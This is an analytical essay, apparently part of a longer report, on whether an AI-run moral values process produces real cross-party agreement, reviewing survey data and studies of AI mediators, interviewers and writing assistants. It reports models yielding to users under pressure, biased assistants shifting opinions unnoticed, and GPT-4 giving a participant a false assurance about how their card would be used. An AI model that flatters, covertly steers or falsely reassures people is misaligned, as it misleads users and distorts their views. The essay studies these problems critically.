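MGE's homework scenario can be compared directly with an old survey question. Since 1992, the American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey of US voters, has asked people which of two qualities is more important in a child. In ANES (2024), the choices included curiosity or good manners, independence or respect for elders, and obedience or self-reliance. Researchers combine the answers into a measure, often called authoritarianism, of how much people prefer order and conformity to independence. The questions are useful for predicting people's politics because they never mention politics.

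In an interview with Grossmann (2026), *How authoritarian parenting attitudes explain our political divides*, the political scientists Christopher Federico and Christopher Weber discuss their finding that Americans' preferences for obedient or independent children increasingly structure their views on social and cultural issues. As the parties have come to disagree about culture, people with different preferences have sorted themselves politically.

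Researchers usually publish the combined measure, so recent party figures for the curiosity question alone are scarce, although anyone can calculate them from the public data. Results by ideology point the same way. In the Pew Research Center's *Teaching the Children* (2014), consistent liberals were more likely than others to think teaching curiosity is important. The survey asked more than 3,000 adults about 12 qualities, according to Time, and curiosity ranked tenth overall, while good manners ranked fourth.

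Efrén Pérez and Marc Hetherington showed in *Authoritarianism in Black and White* (2014) that the child-rearing questions do not measure the same thing among Black and white Americans. Many Black Democrats choose respect and obedience, so comparing all Democrats with all Republicans understates the gap between white Democrats and white Republicans.

Unlike ANES, the Pew Research Center's survey let people rate each quality separately, and large majorities in every ideological group said that good manners were important. People who agree that manners matter can still disagree about priorities when they have to choose between manners and curiosity.

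One explanation, favorable to MGE's designers, is that participants agreed curiosity is wiser than discipline because they were thinking about one boy with unfinished homework, not about children in general. Someone who puts good manners first may still believe that interest works better than pressure for getting homework done. Discipline is also different from manners, and a child can be both polite and curious. If this explanation is right, ANES requires a choice that parents rarely face, and asking about a particular situation reveals agreement that the survey misses.

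The other explanation is that participants did not face the choice, because GPT-4's story about astronomy let them pick curiosity without giving anything up. If the narrator had become so absorbed that they stopped doing the dishes, the vote might have been closer to the survey results.

A small experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would ask Republicans and Democrats the ANES question, then ask whether the parent should rely more on the boy's interests or on firm rules, without giving them a story first. If the parties split on the ANES question but agree about the boy, the agreement comes from the particular situation, as the designers would hope. If they split on both questions and agree only after reading about astronomy, the agreement comes from the story.

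### Which kinds of agreement survive

People who agree that something matters usually still agree when the question changes. Liberals and conservatives both value good manners when Pew asks about them, and nearly all voters in 1960 valued free speech. MGE's finding that both parties care about the girl's conscience and her access to wise advice would probably hold under other wordings too. This kind of agreement is also the easiest to get, since people can accept a consideration without accepting any limit on what else they care about.

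People can also agree on how to rank values, if the ranking isn't already tied to their politics. Blumenau and Lauderdale's participants compared pairs of wrongs, and although Americans called the two about the same in 32% of comparisons, Biden and Trump voters ranked the wrongs almost identically. That is stronger evidence of shared morality than anything in the MGE trial, because participants were not given a story that led them to the answer. But the wrongs they compared were things like lies about days off and mistreated dogs. People's choices between order and independence, which are close to what the parties now stand for, follow their politics.

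Agreement on verdicts depends heavily on wording when the case is controversial. Support for a hate group's rally nearly halved when the opening clause of the question changed, and a tailored argument can move people on abortion. Researchers who want to know whether Republicans and Democrats agree about what ChatGPT should tell the girl therefore need to word the question in several ways and include both sides' concerns. Agreement is most likely to last on everyday conduct that neither party has claimed as its own issue. The homework scenario is thus a better candidate than abortion, though this may not hold if the question becomes whether the boy should simply do as he is told.

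## Experiments with language models as interviewers and mediators

In MGE, a language model asks the questions, writes the cards and writes the stories that people vote on. Its designers admit that the model's biases could affect the results. Nobody appears to have rerun MGE with a human interviewer or a differently instructed model. But since 2023 researchers have tested language models that draft shared statements, suggest wording and conduct interviews. Some of these experiments had a control group, which the MGE trial lacked.

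### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help small groups find common ground. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought agreement would emerge if rational people deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

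Groups usually had five members. Each person spent five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The rest took four steps:

1. A language model drafted many possible group statements from the opinions.
2. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the software combined the predictions like votes in a ranked-choice election to decide which drafts to show.
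3. The members ranked those drafts themselves and wrote private criticisms of the winner.
4. The system drafted new statements that took account of the criticisms, and the members ranked these too.

In one experiment, a member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus if the group liked their statement best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals.

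Tessler and colleagues also asked participants where they stood on each question before and after the session. They could therefore measure agreement on verdicts, which the MGE trial could not. Their index was

agreement = |% who agree − % who disagree|

so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one of the three main experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When one person in a group of five joins the majority, the score goes up by 40 points, so an average of eight is roughly one such change in every five discussions. Participants reported no change in their own view 60% of the time.

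The most useful comparison involved 75 groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions but never saw a group statement. Agreement in those groups did not change, so the drafted statements must have helped opinions converge in the other groups. A person may be able to write statements that work as well, because opinions also converged in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's version.

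This is encouraging for Joe Edelman, who expects people who share values to move closer to agreeing on what to do. But participants in these experiments started from their positions on a policy, and the machine wrote those positions into the text they ranked. The result supports mediation between stated positions, but gives little evidence about setting positions aside first. The team also screened out questions that might provoke offensive comments, which may have removed the fiercest disputes. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

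Views on asylum may have shifted because the model was steering people. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements leaning one way tended to shift that way, and found no reliable relationship. But the assembly was small, so the check could have missed a modest effect.

### What happens to minority views

To see whose opinions the statements reflected, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers and located it on a line running from "disagree" to "agree". They then treated the group statement as a mixture of the two camps:

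statement = *w* × minority opinion + (1 − *w*) × majority opinion

The minority averaged 29% of a group, and the first statements gave it a matching weight (*w* = 0.29). After the criticisms, its weight rose to 0.36. People still moved toward the majority more often than away from it. In rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority grew about 30% of the time and the minority 20 to 26%.

A position on a single line shows which way a statement leans, but not whether it preserves anyone's reasons. A lukewarm statement could score well and still leave out the argument the minority cared about most. The rise from 0.29 to 0.36 is more informative, because it suggests the minority gained something by objecting. MGE participants could also ask for changes to their cards, but in the one published interview, the participant objected twice and the card didn't change.

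Other models do worse with minorities when they summarize many people at once. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on collections of Americans' opinions and scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary captured each person's view. On tariffs, scores for people who thought their opinion differed from most Americans' were up to 0.08 lower than everyone else's, slightly more than the difference in overall score between the best and worst models. On an open question about how AI changes life, the gap was about 0.02. These figures are rough because a small trained model did the scoring, and it agreed only moderately with human raters. A values card avoids this problem because it describes only one person, but the MGE software can still lose a minority's views when it merges cards.

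Several critics think the Habermas Machine has the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation, and that Habermas himself never wanted deliberation organized around reaching consensus. It also reports Oleart and Palomo Hernández's worry that technical fixes like this one depoliticize public decisions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that developers could prompt the system to highlight disagreement instead.

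The machine's developers accept some of this in a follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*. They write that common ground can mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without deeply believing them. A useful statement might describe what the group agrees on and where it still disagrees. They also warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". The instruction to write values cards that people of different ideologies can embrace carries the same risk.

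### When the model suggests the words

Other experiments test whether people absorb opinions from a model that helps them write. In the first large one, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had configured to favor one side. Those people were twice as likely as people without the assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with it, according to Waldron (*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023). Their answers to a later survey also shifted toward the assistant's side.

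*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same with 2,582 people, on issues including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Most participants did not notice the bias. *Science Advances* published the study in March 2026. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale, which would be large for a few minutes of writing. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift, and the suggestions had more effect than ready-written arguments.

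These assistants were designed to favor one side, whereas nobody told the MGE interviewer to favor a side on abortion. But the interviewer's influence would work in a similar way. When people finish a sentence that a model began, they write part of the opinion themselves. In the published MGE interview, the participant repeated the chatbot's phrases about confidence and alignment. That may be harmless, but people in the experiments changed their minds without noticing during this kind of exchange.

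*Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on interviews with 19 people about writing with AI and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, suggests why the chance to edit may not protect people from a model's influence. Writers often began reading the model's suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, and then elaborated on them. They felt fully in control because they could always change the text. MGE participants at least talk for several minutes before they see a card, but after that they are in much the same position, because they judge a finished text and can ask for changes.

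Models can also impose a style or a culture without arguing for anything. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes earlier studies in which people wrote more positive reviews with a positively skewed model, and essays written with some models were more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals. With AI suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. If GPT-4 similarly steered values cards toward talk of growth and feelings, different people's cards would look more alike. No experiment has measured this effect on values cards.

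A transition story is closer to a prewritten argument than to a conversation, since the participant only reads it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared the two formats. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, then either talked with a model that was trying to persuade them or read a persuasive message it had written, and gave a second rating. Both changed participants' ratings, but conversation changed them considerably more.

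The MGE interview is not clearly a bigger worry than the stories, because a story can win a vote by convincing readers only that its narrator became wiser. Readers can accept that without changing their own minds about anything. Persuasion experiments therefore probably understate how easily a story can create an edge in the moral graph, and overstate how much the story changes what the voter believes.

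### Models that smooth over disagreement

Chantal Mouffe held that conflict ought to stay visible. If she was right, a model needs to be able to keep it visible even when the user would prefer agreement. Varad Vishwarupe, Nigel Shadbolt and Marina Jirotka tested this in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (May 2026). They argue that training on human ratings teaches models to agree with the user. Such a model may express many views across its users while still telling each one what they already think.

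They wrote 198 short scripts about health, money, politics, relationships, work and disputed facts. In each one, the user makes a claim and asks for support, then insists without offering any new reason. One user says that mandatory voting is authoritarianism, for example, and then demands that the model "just agree". Three outside coders scored the model's final reply, and the average over all *n* replies is the Pluralistic Repair Score:

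score = (1/*n*) × Σ *S* × *G* × *R*

*S* is 1 if the reply acknowledges that its perspective is partial. *G* is 1 if the reply names the opposing view or the evidence against the user. *R* is 1 if the model holds its position with reasons or changes it for a new reason, 0 if it simply gives way, and a value in between for mixed cases.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 198 | 100 |
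| Final reply moved toward the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
| Changes of position made for a new reason | 18.4% | 11.2% |
| Changes of position that simply gave way | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Average score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Both models scored highest on disputed facts and lowest on relationships. This suggests they may do poorly in conversations about values, where they have no facts to rely on.

The study has serious limits. Vishwarupe and colleagues call it illustrative. They wrote every script themselves, no real users took part, and newer models have since replaced both of these. Because the scripted user never offers a reason, a model could make a principled change only by thinking of a new reason itself, so the low share of such changes is unsurprising. The coders also had to count doubtful cases as giving way, which pushes that figure up. (The paper says at one point that it should be read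 as a lower bound, which seems backward.)

Claude's average score of 0.21 is also hard to reconcile with the formula. An average of *S* × *G* × *R* cannot be higher than the average of *S* alone, yet only 11.6% of Claude's final replies acknowledged a partial perspective. The finding that models tend to yield is safer to use because it does not depend on the score.

It also describes what happened in the published MGE interview, where GPT-4 answered the demand for a Christians-only card with a false assurance about how the card would be used. To score well on Vishwarupe's measure, GPT-4 would have had to say that other people might want the opposite and that the card could also guide replies to them.

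*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype chatbot designed for discussing moral disagreements on subjects such as abortion, immigration and war. It asks users what they believe, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for them to confirm. Another model uses the summary to construct a coherent opposing view, which the chatbot argues with the user. At the end, the user gets an account of where the two sides agreed and disagreed.

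Much like MGE, CONSIDER starts with an interview and a summary, but its summary keeps what the person believes and how strongly they believe it, both of which an MGE card can leave out. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026, but the team has not yet tested it on ordinary users, so nobody knows whether arguing with it helps people understand their opponents or only hardens their views. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also warn that people may gradually adopt the system's vocabulary, and they think the risk is greatest when it summarizes the user's position.

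### AI interviewers on politics

The best evidence on what people tell a neutral AI interviewer about a divisive subject comes from Germany. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, analyzed interviews with 571 people about migration. They instructed the model to take no position and to ask follow-up questions without steering. Each interview lasted about ten minutes, and a standard survey followed.

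Supporters of different parties raised different issues about migration. Humanitarian concerns made up 12% of what supporters of the left-wing Die Linke said and 1% of what supporters of the far-right AfD said. Supporters of the center-left SPD and the pro-business FDP were only about a point apart on an 11-point scale of how far to restrict immigration, but social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters said and 9% of what FDP supporters said.

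This counts somewhat against the idea that people on both sides have the same considerations in mind behind their slogans. It does not refute MGE, whose designers also found small differences between the parties' first answers and based their claim on what people endorsed afterward. An AfD supporter who never mentions refugees' suffering might still agree, if asked, that it matters. Wuttke and colleagues present the party comparisons as exploratory, and they lost many participants, partly because they could not match about a quarter of the interviews to the survey answers.

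Their analysis also shows that when nobody asks for a story, people mostly make claims and evaluations. These made up 51 to 58% of the points in every party's interviews, while personal anecdotes made up only 9 to 11%. MGE's interviewer discourages claims and evaluations and asks for personal stories instead. That may be a good way to learn something new about people, but the answers are not a typical sample of how they think about politics.

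Participants said the interview captured their views much better than the survey did, yet many would rather take the survey next time. They felt well represented by an interviewer that left their political claims as they were, so MGE's high satisfaction scores look less distinctive. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends judging such systems by the quality of deliberation instead of user satisfaction, and warns against collapsing different perspectives into a false consensus.

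Instructing a chatbot to interview well does not guarantee that it will. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, coded all 428 turns that a voice model took in interviews with 15 students about their use of AI. They had told it to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of the turns in which it asked a question contained more than one. It asked for more detail about something the student had said in only 4.9% of all its turns. It often praised answers instead of acknowledging them neutrally. The subject was harmless, but in an interview about abortion, participants could easily take praise as a sign of which answers are wanted. MGE's instruction to avoid planting values is therefore weak evidence that its chatbot did not plant any.

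The choice of model also affects the interviews. When Wuttke's team tried GPT-5 with the prompts they had written for GPT-4o, the interviewer lost focus and asked far too many questions, so they went back to GPT-4o. Anyone who repeats the MGE trial with a current model will have to check that the interviews are still comparable to the original ones.

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a human or an AI interviewer in *Can AI interview?*, the only randomized comparison of the two covered here. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65% more text. Some students skipped questions from the AI, but none skipped questions from a human. The interviews were not about morals or politics, and nobody appears to have made the same comparison on abortion. Gathering more text also would not show whether a summary of it is faithful.

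Asking people to confirm a summary may not settle that either. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) describes a survey in which people named the country's most important problem. Some participants then received the software's interpretation of their answer, followed by the question "Is that correct?" People confirmed some wrong interpretations, apparently because saying yes is easier than correcting a machine. The question is harder for an MGE participant looking at a card, because a card contains several claims and most of them may be right.

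### A comparison of three interviews

None of these studies gives people different interviews about the same moral question and then checks whether Republicans and Democrats agree on the answer. That experiment would test MGE's central claim and would not be especially hard to run.

Researchers would use MGE's abortion scenario and randomly assign Republicans and Democrats to one of three interviews. All three would use the same model and last 15 minutes.

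- The reflective interview would use MGE's own questions, about what people attend to when they choose well and about their experiences.
- The political interview would ask what the law should permit, whose rights are at stake and what people owe one another.
- The neutral interview would ask what ChatGPT should tell the girl and why, and follow up only with requests to say more.

Afterward, everyone would rate, from 0 to 100, the same few replies to the girl. People from both sides would write the replies beforehand, so that no reply benefited from a model's style. One might urge her to keep the baby, another explain how to reach a clinic, and a third send her to someone she trusts. Participants would also choose which concerns ChatGPT should consider from a fixed list, including the fetus, God's commands and the girl's own judgment, and say which should take priority when they conflict.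 The main result would be the gap between the average Republican and Democratic ratings of each reply.

The sample would have to be larger than MGE's. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 30, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference in the party gap between two of the interviews. With *n* people from each party in each interview, the standard error of that difference is 2 × 30/√*n*. It has to be about 2.14, so *n* is about 784 and the total is about 4,700. If the same people also rated the replies a few weeks earlier, and their earlier and later ratings correlated at 0.8, about 1,700 people would be enough. The gap of a few weeks matters because people who had just stated a verdict might defend it in the interview.

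| Result | What it would favor |
|---|---|
| The parties' ratings are closer after the reflective interview than after the neutral one, and still closer a month later | The designers, because reflection would have changed verdicts |
| The parties endorse the same concerns after all three interviews, but their ratings stay equally far apart | The designers on considerations, and the critics on verdicts |
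| The parties endorse the same concerns only after the reflective interview, and their ratings stay equally far apart | The critics, because the question would have produced the agreement |
| Ratings are further apart after the political interview, and the same after the other two | The designers' view that political talk adds conflict, but not their view that reflection removes it |

The result in the top row would need one more check, because the interviewer might have persuaded people. Coders who do not know a participant's party could mark which way the chatbot's comments leaned, and half the interviews could use a different model. If both parties moved, and the choice of model made little difference, the designers would have strong evidence that reflection brings people together. If only Republicans moved, toward the reply that the chatbot's comments favored, the critics would have the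 better explanation.
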